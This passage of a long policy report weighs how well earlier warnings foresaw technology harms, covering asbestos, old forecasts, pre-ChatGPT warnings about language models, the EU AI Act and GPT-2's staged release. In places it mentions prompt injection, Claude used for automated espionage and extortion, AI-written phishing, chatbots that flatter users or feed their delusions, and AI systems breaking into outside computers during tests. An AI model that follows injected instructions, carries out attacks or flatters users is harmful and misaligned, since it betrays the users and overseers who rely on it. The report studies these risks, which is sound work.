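The 2001 report's editors asked industry for cases in which regulators took precautions that proved unnecessary, but received no suitable examples. Hansen and Tickner therefore searched books, articles and websites, and interviewed experts in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged false alarms, most of them from a few works by critics of regulation, and checked each against later scientific reviews. They counted a case as a false alarm only if it involved government action and scientists were highly confident that the suspected risk did not exist.

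Only four of the 88 cases were false alarms: swine flu, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and Southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease. Another 28 were real risks, including damage to the ozone layer and lung cancer from second-hand smoke. Scientists had not settled whether 32 more were real. The government had never regulated 11 others. In seven cases the critics had defined the risk too narrowly, and in six, reducing one risk increased another.

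The critics' list was therefore poor evidence of overregulation. But "four out of 88" is also a poor estimate of how often warnings are false. If all 32 unsettled cases proved harmless, the number of false warnings would rise from four to 36. The definition also leaves out false warnings that the public acted on but governments did not. For example, vaccination rates in Britain fell after a small study in 1998 suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. Large studies found no link. Hansen and Tickner classed this as an "unregulated alarm" because no government had restricted the vaccine.

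The two volumes conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed harms, but their evidence cannot establish this. The 2001 report covered only harms that somebody had failed to prevent, and the 88 cases were complaints.

### Predictions about the telephone

Warnings about asbestos concerned a material already in use, but technology assessment often requires looking further ahead. The telephone is an early test of how well people do this. The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool reviewed predictions of its social effects made from 1876 to the Second World War, to find out which had been good and why. One failed prediction, that the telephone would defeat crime, came from journalists and reformers rather than the telephone's developers or experts on policing. Pool also found surprisingly few serious forecasts of these effects, or even later analyses of them.

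Other predictions are hard to mark right or wrong. When Alexander Graham Bell showed his telephone in Philadelphia in 1876, he used it to transmit Hamlet's soliloquy, not a conversation. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* recounts that many people at the time expected the telephone to carry performances to an audience. People did later listen to concerts at home, but mostly by radio, so the prediction was roughly right about what people would want but wrong about which machine would provide it.

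### Studies that score forecasts

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions by Americans with what later happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Experts predicted developments in their own field no better than other people did. *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*, a textbook section on forecasting, gives Wise's results for 18 areas of technology. The share of correct predictions ranged from 18 per cent for housing to 78 per cent for new materials, with a median of 45 per cent.

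Richard Albright found a similar rate for more recent forecasts in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). He asked eight experts to judge 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had predicted in 1967 for the year 2000. The experts used a five-point scale, and a forecast counted as accurate if its average score was in the top two grades. About 45 per cent passed. The figure was about 80 per cent in computing and communications, and no other field exceeded 50 per cent. "Pervasive business use of computers" was among the highest-scoring forecasts, and human hibernation lasting months was among the lowest.

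Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the predictions. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, takes this as a sign of great overconfidence, though he admits that their wording can be read in other ways.

Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine features of a forecast and found that only the method and how far ahead the forecaster was looking affected its accuracy. They counted a forecast as correct if the event happened within a margin of the predicted year equal to 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and that year. A prediction made ten years ahead could be wrong by three years, and one made 20 years ahead by six.

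Even with this extra allowance, only 14 per cent of forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were correct, compared with about 38 per cent of those looking up to ten years ahead, according to the summary in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018). Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best for predicting when.

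Kott and Perconti themselves reached a more hopeful result. They took 81 predictions for 2020 from five works of the 1990s, including an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the predictions in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the overall accuracy was "quite high". But this test was easier than the one in Fye's study, where a forecast could fail because the technology arrived too early or too late. Here, a weapon earned full marks if a finished version had passed its tests anywhere in the world by 2020, even if no army used it, and the scientists could give partial credit.

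These hit rates are hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that past forecasting exercises rarely included a simple method for comparison or recorded how confident the forecasters were. Many predictions were also too vague to score. For example, a 1964 prediction of "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 did not specify how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable.

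### Predicting arrival and predicting effects

Most of these forecasts concern whether or when a technology will arrive rather than how it will affect people. Somebody in 1967 could have correctly predicted that businesses would buy computers without foreseeing what would happen to their typists. Kott and Perconti excluded political and military circumstances from their scoring to judge the technology by itself. Their result is encouraging for an army planning its research budget, but we can learn little from it about whether anyone can foresee how a new weapon will change a war.

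Wise found that people were significantly worse at predicting the effects of technical change than at predicting the change itself. This supports Collingridge's doubts about forecasting, although it is one study of American predictions from before 1940. Kott and Perconti describe a small study of mental health care with a more encouraging result. In 1981, forecasters predicted that nine developments would occur within 30 years and that nine others would not. They were right about 13 of the 18, compared with about nine expected by chance.

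### From warning to action

The history of asbestos poses a problem for supporters of staged deployment. Deane and Murray learned of the danger from people already working with asbestos, much as OpenAI expects to learn from people who use its models. Institutions received this evidence early but did very little about it.

The history of asbestos is also a problem for supporters of assessment. A British government committee studied asbestos from 1976 and recommended tighter limits in 1979. The government put the recommendations into effect only after a 1982 television documentary about Alice Jefferson, a 47-year-old woman with mesothelioma who had worked at an asbestos plant for a few months. The committee's thorough study was useful once the public demanded action, because its recommendations were ready, but it had not brought about that action by itself.

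Despite these failures, institutions sometimes move fast. The European Environment Agency chose many of its cases because officials had acted late, but according to PreventionWeb, five stories in the 2013 volume show the benefits of acting quickly. The American government decided on mass vaccination within two months of the Fort Dix outbreak. It had to act before the next flu season, and no powerful industry stood to lose. Officials dealing with asbestos had no such deadline, and a profitable industry had strong reason to ask for more evidence.

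Slow harms are a particular problem for staged deployment. If a government had allowed asbestos in one factory and watched the workers closely for four years, it would probably have found no asbestosis, since the 1930 survey found none among people with such short service. It would then have had good evidence for moving to the next stage. To avoid that mistake, somebody would have had to suspect a slow lung disease in advance and insist on a longer trial.

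## Warnings about language models published before ChatGPT

A language model learns to write by predicting which words come next in vast amounts of text. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a language model, on 30 November 2022. By then, researchers and parliamentary offices had been warning about AI-made text, speech and video for several years. Most of their warnings were about effects on people, which forecasters have found harder to predict than inventions. Many of these warnings can be checked by late 2026.

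### A workshop, a literature review and commissioned studies

In February 2017, specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism met for a workshop in Oxford. A year later, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), a report by 26 authors, presented the workshop's findings along with further research. It covered only deliberate harm, leaving out accidents and mass unemployment, and only technology that existed or was plausible within five years.

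"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) based much of its argument on the cost of labour. A crude fraudulent email can go to millions of people but fools very few of them. A "spear-phishing" email, written for one person, fools more but takes skilled work. If AI did the research and writing, attackers could send tailored messages in bulk, even in languages they did not speak. The paper predicted that familiar attacks would therefore become cheaper and more common, and that new ones would appear, such as impersonation with a synthetic voice. According to the paper, no publicly documented attack was then known to have used AI, although 62 per cent of those surveyed at a security conference expected one within 12 months.

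In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, listed 21 risks. They gathered them from research in several fields, civil society reports and the news, and added some from their own experience. They finished the work in the summer of 2021 and published it that December, a year before ChatGPT. They marked 11 risks as "observed", such as stereotyping and leaks of private data, and ten as "anticipated", including scams, malicious code and worse jobs. Only the anticipated risks are forecasts. The list excludes harms from training the models and any that depended on capabilities several years away.

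The Dutch interior ministry commissioned a study of disinformation from the Rathenau Instituut, the Netherlands' technology assessment body. For the study, *Digital threats to democracy*, van Boheemen, Munnichs and Dujso (2020) searched the literature, interviewed experts, wrote two case studies and discussed the results at an expert meeting. They looked five years ahead because they thought the field was moving too fast for a longer view to be of much use. They covered text synthesis, voice cloning and automated accounts, with case studies on deepfakes (convincing fake videos) and "psychographing" (fitting messages to people's personalities). The institute drew on the study in a briefing, *Desinformatie bestrijden censuur vermijden* (Rathenau Instituut, 2020), which warned that underestimating disinformation could delay necessary measures.

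STOA, the European Parliament's technology panel, requested the Rathenau Instituut's study *Tackling deepfakes in European Policy* (2021). Other parliamentary work was further from chatbots. TAB, the German parliament's technology assessment office, published a preliminary study of social bots in 2017 and later wrote reports on data mining and on algorithms in digital media. According to TAB's calendar, the Bundestag debated those later reports in early 2023. The British parliamentary office published short briefings on interpretable machine learning in 2020 and on AI in healthcare in 2021.

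### Ten predictions and what happened

Most of the warnings say "may" or "could", and Brundage and colleagues said that their scenarios were not definitive forecasts. The table treats each warning as a firm prediction, which is a stricter reading than the wording supports. Nobody can date exactly when most of these harms became widespread, so lead time runs from publication to the event listed.

| Prediction | Published | Event | Lead time | Verdict |
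|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use AI to write tailored phishing emails in bulk | February 2018 | FBI warning about AI-written phishing, December 2024 | 6 years 10 months | Right but mistimed |
| Criminals impersonate people with synthetic voices | February 2018 | First widely reported theft, March 2019 | 1 year 1 month | Right |
| AI carries out hacking with little human help | February 2018 | Espionage campaign, September 2025 | 7 years 7 months | Right but mistimed |
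| One person attacks with many autonomous drones | February 2018 | No well-documented case by February 2023 | None | Wrong within five years |
| Easy-to-use apps make deepfakes common | October 2020 | OpenAI's Sora video app, September 2025 | 4 years 11 months | Right |
| Messages fitted to personality mislead large numbers of people | October 2020 | Experiments in 2025 found little gain from personalising | None | Wrong so far |
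| Language models make influence campaigns cheaper | December 2021 | OpenAI reports five campaigns using its models, May 2024 | 2 years 5 months | Right |
| People rely on human-like chatbots for emotional support | December 2021 | OpenAI's estimate of emotional attachment, October 2025 | 3 years 10 months | Right |
| Automation cuts customer-service jobs | December 2021 | Call-centre employment falls after December 2023 | 2 years | Right so far, cause uncertain |
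| Language models displace workers or free them for better work | December 2021 | Either outcome would fit | None | Too vague to score |

"Mistimed" means that clear evidence came after the authors' five-year window. The University of Cambridge's press release, *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, gave a longer period, "the coming decade". The predictions about phishing and hacking were on time by that standard, so part of the verdict depends on which document one uses.

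Later evidence supported the reasoning about phishing. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 101 volunteers were sent emails. Generic messages got 12 per cent of recipients to click a link. Messages that an AI system had researched and written got 54 per cent, the same as messages by human experts. In *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud*, published in December 2024, the FBI warned that criminals were using AI for spear phishing and that foreign criminals used it to avoid mistakes in English. In 2025 former workers at scam compounds in south-east Asia told Reuters that they had routinely used ChatGPT.

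Sending mass email was already cheap, so Weidinger and colleagues expected AI to help scammers more by keeping up the conversation once a victim replied, which at the time needed a person. The Reuters interviews support this expectation, though people were still running the scams.

The 2019 voice theft was small. A British energy company lost about €220,000 when its chief executive believed he was talking to his boss in Germany. By May 2025 the FBI was warning that people had been impersonating senior American officials with AI-generated voice messages.

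Automated hacking took longer to appear. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described how a group it linked to the Chinese state used the company's Claude model against about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Earlier that year, Anthropic had reported that a criminal used Claude to extort at least 17 organisations and to study their stolen accounts to decide how much ransom to demand. Brundage and colleagues had predicted almost exactly this in 2018, writing that criminals would use data to estimate victims' willingness to pay. They also seem to have been right that AI would mainly expand existing threats. In November 2026 Britain's cybersecurity agency reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks but described them as faster, cheaper and more persistent rather than novel, according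 to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026).

The Dutch prediction about deepfake apps came true just within its five-year limit, but it was not difficult to make, because simple face-swapping apps already existed in 2020. By the 2026 American midterm elections, political campaigns were using deepfakes openly. Fortune reported that one advertisement showed a Texas Senate candidate delivering a speech the candidate never gave.

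The 2018 and Dutch publications both warned about personalised persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed politics with AI models. Tailoring the arguments to the individual made little difference. Models persuaded people more when they packed their answers with factual claims, and the more persuasive models tended to be less accurate. The results suggest that the forecasters chose the wrong mechanism, although a secret campaign might work differently from these experiments with willing participants.

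Weidinger and colleagues thought the greatest danger from influence campaigns was arguably that large numbers of fake voices would create false "majority opinions". The evidence so far does not support this. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (The Record, 2026) described two campaigns that OpenAI had stopped. The Iranian operators posted AI-written comments on social media, which seemed to attract little attention. The Russian operators set up a front research centre in Latin America, hired local people who apparently did not know whom they worked for, and used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents. Some of their claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. AI made both campaigns cheaper, but the successful Russian one also needed an office and staff.

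The 2021 list correctly anticipated that people would rely on chatbots, but it understated the consequences. In its hypothetical example, an anxious user asks for therapy and a chatbot claims to be a qualified practitioner. The expected harms were misplaced trust, disappointment and the disclosure of private information. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. By then bereaved families were suing chatbot companies over suicides.

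On jobs, Weidinger and colleagues relied on forecasts by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which expected fewer customer-service workers by 2029 but rapidly growing demand for translators. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (Revelio Labs, 2026) reports employment 5.3 per cent below its peak of December 2023. That fits the first forecast, although the figure is global and other causes are possible. The bureau had abandoned the second by 2024, when it expected translators' jobs to grow more slowly than average. Weidinger and colleagues also judged widespread unemployment unlikely in the short to medium term, and they appear to have been right. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement …*, found that the damage was concentrated among the young, with employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations 19 per cent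 below that of their peers. None of the earlier warnings had singled out people starting their careers.

### Harms missing from the lists

Chatbots can harm people by agreeing with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that flattered users excessively, and chatbots have encouraged some users' delusions. Weidinger and colleagues discussed chatbots that agree with a user's stereotypes, but had no entry for flattery or delusion.

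Attackers can also hide instructions in a web page or an email so that an AI assistant reading it follows them instead of the user's. Security specialists call this prompt injection, and in 2025 OWASP, a software security foundation, ranked it first among the risks of applications built on language models. Brundage and colleagues warned that attackers would exploit weaknesses in AI systems, but their examples were corrupted training data and altered images. Defending against those would not have prepared anyone for an instruction in plain English.

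*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) described someone deliberately flooding a channel with noise. People can also cause this harm without intending to. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used software project curl, stopped paying rewards for security reports in January 2026 because so many people, mostly seeking the reward, were submitting worthless reports written with AI.

The 2018 and 2021 reports both deliberately exclude AI systems that cause harm on their own initiative, such as those that broke into outside computers during tests in 2026. Both refer readers to separate research on AI safety, so the field was already studying this risk, but a legislator who read only these two reports would have missed it.

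### How quickly parliaments responded to ChatGPT

Among parliaments with documented dates, Germany's acted first. A parliamentary committee commissioned a study on 10 February 2023, 72 days after ChatGPT's release (TAB, *Study launched on the impact of ChatGPT and comparable systems*, 2023). The committee published the study, *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung* (Albrecht, 2023), on 21 April, 70 days after commissioning it. The study covered business, health, public communication and law, with a special focus on education. The committee discussed it with experts on 26 April (TAB, *Study on ChatGPT for the German Bundestag*, 2023).

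The study took far less time than a full study by the US Office of Technology Assessment, but the committee took slightly longer to request it than TAB took to complete it. TAB had been following language models for some time and could have started earlier if it had not needed a request. The study attracted wide attention, and its success helped persuade TAB to introduce a short format for urgent subjects.

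Other institutions were slower. EPTA, the European network of parliamentary technology assessment offices, published *Generative Artificial Intelligence. Opportunities, Risks and Policy Challenges* (2023) in October, ten months after ChatGPT appeared. The British contribution dealt with jobs. The offices knew that speed was a problem. The Austrian contributors wrote that technology assessment "has to be even faster than before", and the German contributors wanted to test its established procedures. STOA held a workshop on 7 November (García Higuera, *Generative AI*, 2023).

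### Who used the earlier warnings

The clearest case of influence is inside DeepMind. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese et al., 2022) describes Sparrow, an experimental chatbot that DeepMind trained to follow 23 rules, some of them taken from the 2021 list of risks. The rules prohibited Sparrow from pretending to be human or building a relationship with the user. Several people had worked on both papers, which probably helped. But DeepMind never released Sparrow to the public, and OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after the Sparrow paper appeared.

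The 2018 report may have influenced OpenAI. Three of its authors worked there, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. The report suggested studying whether developers should delay some publications, and whether they could offer a powerful system as a central service without releasing its technical details. OpenAI later handled GPT-2 and GPT-3 in ways that closely resemble these ideas. The three employees were well placed to promote them, but OpenAI also wanted the income from its API.

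Evidence that lawmakers used the warnings is weaker. The 2021 deepfake study proposed policy options for inclusion in the EU's AI legislation. But the European Commission had already proposed a duty to label deepfakes that April, before the study came out, so that rule cannot have come from the study. In Germany, the federal government told the Bundestag in 2023 that the scientific evidence did not yet allow a conclusive assessment of ChatGPT's opportunities and risks. That was a reasonable answer about a new product, but many of the risks had been described in print for more than a year.

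### Good coverage, poor guidance

A longer list of possible harms will miss fewer of them. Writers risk little by adding an item, because nobody counts it as a false alarm if they wrote only that it might happen. But a list of every conceivable harm would be useless to a minister with the money to prevent two of them, even though its coverage would be perfect.

Weidinger and colleagues classified risks but did not rank them by likelihood or severity, so their list does not show which to deal with first. They wrote the same sentence about each of the ten anticipated risks, that further analysis is needed "to establish the likelihood and circumstances" in which it matters. This was honest, since they were trying to map the subject and called their list a starting point. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks, began with a version of their classification because it was among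 the most cited and covered many common categories.

Cheating in exams, for example, was one of the first harms that schools noticed after ChatGPT's release. In a British survey in 2025, 18 per cent of students said they had put AI-written text directly into their assessed work. Weidinger and colleagues had foreseen cheating, but they gave it one sentence, at the end of a passage on fraud and impersonation, and did not suggest when it might become common or what a school could do. A headteacher would have had to read a long technical report to find that sentence.

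The 2018 report offered more guidance where it explained a mechanism. Anyone who accepted its argument about phishing could have watched for a fall in the cost of tailored messages, and a bank could have stopped treating good grammar as a sign of an honest email. Its formal recommendations, such as that policymakers work closely with technical researchers and that researchers take misuse seriously, were much less specific. The report's stated aim was mainly to draw attention to areas for further study. Neither report was written for a client who had to make a decision, whereas the Office of Technology Assessment wrote its polygraph study for Congress and could estimate roughly how many innocent employees a screening test would accuse.

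## The EU AI Act: a law drafted before general-purpose chatbots

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on AI. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed it in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and published an impact assessment alongside it. An impact assessment compares ways of dealing with a problem and estimates what each would cost and achieve. It is narrower than a technology assessment because its writers are already considering a law, but they still have to judge which harms to expect. Unlike Weidinger and colleagues, the Commission's staff were writing for legislators about to negotiate a law, so their judgements could directly influence policy.

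### How the Commission chose the high-risk uses

The European Commission began preparing the law in 2018, when it appointed a group of 52 experts to advise it. The group wrote ethics guidelines, and more than 350 organisations tested a checklist based on them. In 2020, more than 1,200 people and organisations commented on a policy paper. The Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) compared five options, from a voluntary label to binding rules for all AI. The Commission chose binding rules for "high-risk" AI and voluntary codes of conduct for the rest.

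An AI system could count as high-risk if it was a safety component of a product that already needed outside inspection, such as some medical devices, or if its use was on a list. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives examples of listed uses, including scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who can get a loan.

To draw up the list, staff started with 132 uses of AI from a draft report by international standards bodies and added suggestions from the European Parliament and the public consultation. They judged the uses against ten criteria, including how severe the harm would be, how many people it could affect, whether those people could opt out, whether the outcome was reversible and whether existing law already dealt with the problem.

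The staff admitted that good evidence of harm from AI was "scarce", because there was little data and no system for monitoring it, so they relied partly on judgement. Two of their criteria were how widely people used a system, or were about to use it, and whether it had already caused harm or serious concern. This made the method better at ranking familiar uses than at finding new ones, since staff had to know about a use before they could score it.

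### Why a list of uses fits a chatbot badly

A program that sorts job applications has one purpose, so a legislator can decide how dangerous that purpose is. A language model can sort job applications, write a birthday poem or explain a diagnosis, and its developer may not have planned for any of these uses.

The 2021 proposal based most duties on an AI system's intended use. If a small firm had turned someone else's language model into a recruitment tool, the firm would have been responsible for the quality of training data it had never seen. The model's developer knew what was in the data but would have had far fewer duties, because it had not intended the model for recruitment.

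The Commission considered chatbots mainly as a way of deceiving people. A company would have to tell users that they were talking to a machine, and anyone publishing a deepfake would usually have to label it. The company would have no other obligations for a chatbot unless its intended use was high-risk.

The staff also considered a method that might have coped better, in which the law would set out general criteria and each developer would assess its own system. The European Commission recognised that this could catch dangerous uses that its own list missed, but rejected it because companies would face higher costs and would not know whether the rules applied to them. In the public consultation, 42.5 per cent of respondents supported limiting the binding rules to high-risk AI and 30.6 per cent doubted that this was wise. Several organisations warned of loopholes for supposedly low-risk systems.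 The Commission's choice was reasonable, since companies have an incentive to find their own products safe, but it meant accepting that the list would miss some dangerous uses in return for clearer rules.

### What ChatGPT changed

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| First half of 2022 | The French presidency of the Council proposes a definition of general-purpose AI |
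| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council publishes its position, which covers general-purpose AI |
| June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position, with duties for "foundation models" |
| 9 December 2023 | Parliament and the Council reach a provisional agreement |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first prohibitions apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models apply |

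The Council, which represents the EU member states' governments, had been working on general-purpose AI for months before ChatGPT's release. *The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) traces the definition of general-purpose AI to an amendment by the French presidency, whose term ended in June 2022. The definition covered systems intended for "generally applicable functions", such as question answering and translation, that companies could build into many other systems. The Council's position, which also included obligations for providers of these systems, came out six days after ChatGPT, too soon for the chatbot to have had much effect on it. These dates only partly support the common account, given in *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024), that the surprising arrival of large language models in late 2022 pushed the EU to add general-purpose AI to the law.

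People outside the Council had also noticed the problem. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (2023) cites a September 2022 paper by The Future Society, a policy organisation, on how the Act should define general-purpose AI systems. It also cites a news report that industry groups wanted the Act to leave those systems out.

In June 2023, after ChatGPT's release, Parliament introduced a separate category for foundation models, meaning large models that developers can adapt to many tasks, and gave their providers specific obligations. The final law calls them general-purpose AI models. According to *The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI* (2024), the definition requires that a model learn from a large amount of data, show "significant generality" and perform a wide range of tasks competently. The law has a stricter tier for models with "systemic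 risk", which it identifies mainly by the amount of computing used in training, with a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.

*Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) concludes that ChatGPT caught European policymakers off guard and led to significant changes, including a "parallel governance track" for general-purpose AI. ChatGPT does seem to have led to the separate duties for models, but not to the decision to cover general-purpose AI at all. The Council's position of December 2022 is the best available guide to what the Act would have contained without ChatGPT. At most, ChatGPT caused the differences between that text and the final one, and some of those might have arisen anyway once Parliament joined the negotiations.

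The stricter tier also revived the method that the Commission had rejected in 2021. A developer of a model with systemic risk has to evaluate the model and look for dangers itself, whether or not they belong to a listed use. The Act defines systemic risk by its "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects, so a developer still needs some foresight to comply. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, object that this definition largely ignores how unpredictably failures can spread between connected systems.

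### The position in December 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Most duties for high-risk systems, the centre of the original proposal, still do not apply.

Companies needed technical standards that specified how to meet the high-risk requirements. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write them in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management, and were still working on the others.

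In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a package of amendments to the Act. Parliament and the Council agreed, and the amendments took effect in late July 2026, days before the high-risk duties were due to begin. Those duties now apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, a year later. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gives late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons.

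The Commission's 2021 proposal described the high-risk uses but did not include rules for general-purpose models. Even so, the rules for high-risk uses will start more than two years after the rules for those models. Foreseeing a harm was evidently not the slowest part of regulating it. The rules for models could start sooner partly because developers had a code of practice to follow while the standards were missing. However, according to the European Parliament's timeline, companies are legally presumed to comply only if they follow a harmonised standard.

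*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the law demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the postponement gave more time without fixing this. If so, the high-risk list contains false alarms. That is hard to check before the duties begin, because much of the missing evidence about harm was supposed to come from the monitoring that the Act requires.

### How the Act can change

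Legislators knew that they could not foresee everything, so they gave the Commission ways to update the rules. Each responds to different information.

The Commission can add or remove high-risk uses without a new law. Under the 2021 plan, it would first have to apply the same kind of criteria as before, gather evidence, consult the public and carry out another impact assessment. The 2024 text requires a new use to be at least as risky as those already on the list. Kolt and colleagues say it is unclear what information would be enough to change the list. The criteria tell the Commission what to consider, but not how much harm it must find or how certain it must be. Kolt and colleagues think this vagueness may be an advantage, because precise rules cannot anticipate every case.

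A more serious limit is that the Commission can add uses only within areas that legislators have already chosen. *AIA in-depth #3a*, an analysis by the Dutch organisation ALLAI, criticised this restriction in the 2021 proposal, but the final law kept it. The Commission could add another use of AI in schools, because education is one of the chosen areas. It probably could not add chatbots that keep lonely adults company, however strong the evidence of harm, because companionship is not one of those areas.

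Adding a prohibition requires a new law, which the EU has already passed once. The 2021 impact assessment mentioned British plans to review the law on sexual images made or shared without consent, but it proposed labelling as the remedy for deepfakes. A label does little to help someone whose colleagues are sharing a fake nude picture of her. By 2026, "nudification" apps, which make such pictures from ordinary photographs, were widespread. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final version of the Omnibus, cited their spread and banned them from 2 December 2026. The ban also covers other image generators if people can foreseeably use them this way and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions.

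This is the clearest case of legislators correcting a rule after use of AI showed it was too weak. But they acted only once the harm was widespread, which was too late to protect the earlier victims.

Codes of practice are easier to revise than laws, since companies, experts and officials can rewrite them without a vote in Parliament. Under the 2024 text, new technical standards are a particular reason to revise the code for general-purpose models. As of October 2026 the Commission had not asked anyone to write such standards. A serious incident or a new capability could also lead to a revision, but the Act sets no threshold for either.

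Incident reporting has a more definite trigger. The 2024 text requires providers of high-risk systems to report deaths, serious harm to health, major disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment, normally within 15 days. Developers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents. This should work for a hospital system that recommends a fatal dose, but it would miss slow harms, which produce no single incident to report. The reports on high-risk systems will be of little use until December 2027, when the rules that define those systems begin to apply.

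The Act's closest equivalent to staged deployment is the regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial of a product before its general release. The developer and a public authority agree on a plan, which can include testing with a limited number of people in real conditions. The authority can stop the trial if it finds a serious risk that the developer cannot reduce, whereas a company staging its own release normally makes that decision itself.

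A sandbox trial starts when a developer applies, so the authority learns only about products whose makers want its help. Small companies get priority, which makes sense as industrial policy but means the trials may reveal little about the most powerful models. The Omnibus allows the Commission's AI Office to set up an EU-wide sandbox for certain systems, including some that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It also allows real-world tests outside sandboxes for more kinds of regulated product. Each member state should have at least one sandbox by August 2027, a year later than the 2024 text required, so Europe has few results to judge so far.

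### Did deployment correct the law, or did the draft make correction possible?

On one reading, the public release of ChatGPT corrected an oversight in the Commission's assessment. In 2021 the Commission thought that most chatbots needed little more than a notice telling people they were talking to a machine. Two and a half years later, the final agreement imposed duties on the developers of the models behind them. Those duties were based on a category that Parliament added only after ChatGPT's release, when few policymakers could have ignored the subject.

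But ChatGPT mostly gave legislators a reason to pay attention. Parliament took its position after little more than six months of public use, too early for good evidence about most of the chatbot's social effects. The threshold for the stricter tier is based on the amount of computing used to train a model, which a developer knows before release and nobody could learn by watching people use a chatbot.

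The other reading is that the EU could respond quickly because it already had a draft. Parliament and the Council reached their agreement 374 days after ChatGPT's release. The Commission had spent almost three years preparing its proposal, and the negotiations took another 32 months. At that pace, a law started from scratch in December 2022 would have been ready for agreement in the middle of 2028. The EU would probably have moved faster under pressure, as it did with the Omnibus, which took eight months from proposal to law. But the Omnibus amended an existing law, so its speed is further evidence that having a text in place helps.

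An agreement also doesn't change anyone's behaviour by itself. The duties for general-purpose AI models began to apply 32 months after ChatGPT's release, and the Commission could enforce them only from 44 months after it. The draft saved the EU years of work, but hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots before the rules took effect.

The evidence more strongly supports the draft's effect on how quickly the EU legislated and deployment's effect on what the final duties contained. The Council's early work on general-purpose AI complicates both conclusions. Legislators had found the main gap in the proposal by studying it, before any chatbot had a mass audience. They had not yet decided how much the gap mattered, and ChatGPT probably settled that question.

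## The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for a page or more. It published only a small version at first, to give people time to prepare for such models. It released larger versions in May and August and made the full model public in November.

### What OpenAI feared

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. OpenAI trained it on text from 8 million web pages. On a familiar subject such as Brexit, it produced a reasonable passage about half the time. It also sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

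In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI listed misuses it could already imagine: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, and spam and phishing. It therefore withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It admitted that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that few would at first and that the field would use the time to discuss what to publish. It also asked governments to monitor the social effects of AI and measure how fast its capabilities were growing.

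In February, OpenAI promised to discuss its decision again in six months, but did not commit to releasing the full model. It revised its position in May and adopted what it called a "staged release", MIT Technology Review reported that August.

Many academic researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt. An open letter in The Gradient, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), urged the company to publish the model.

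### The four releases

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | What OpenAI reported at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
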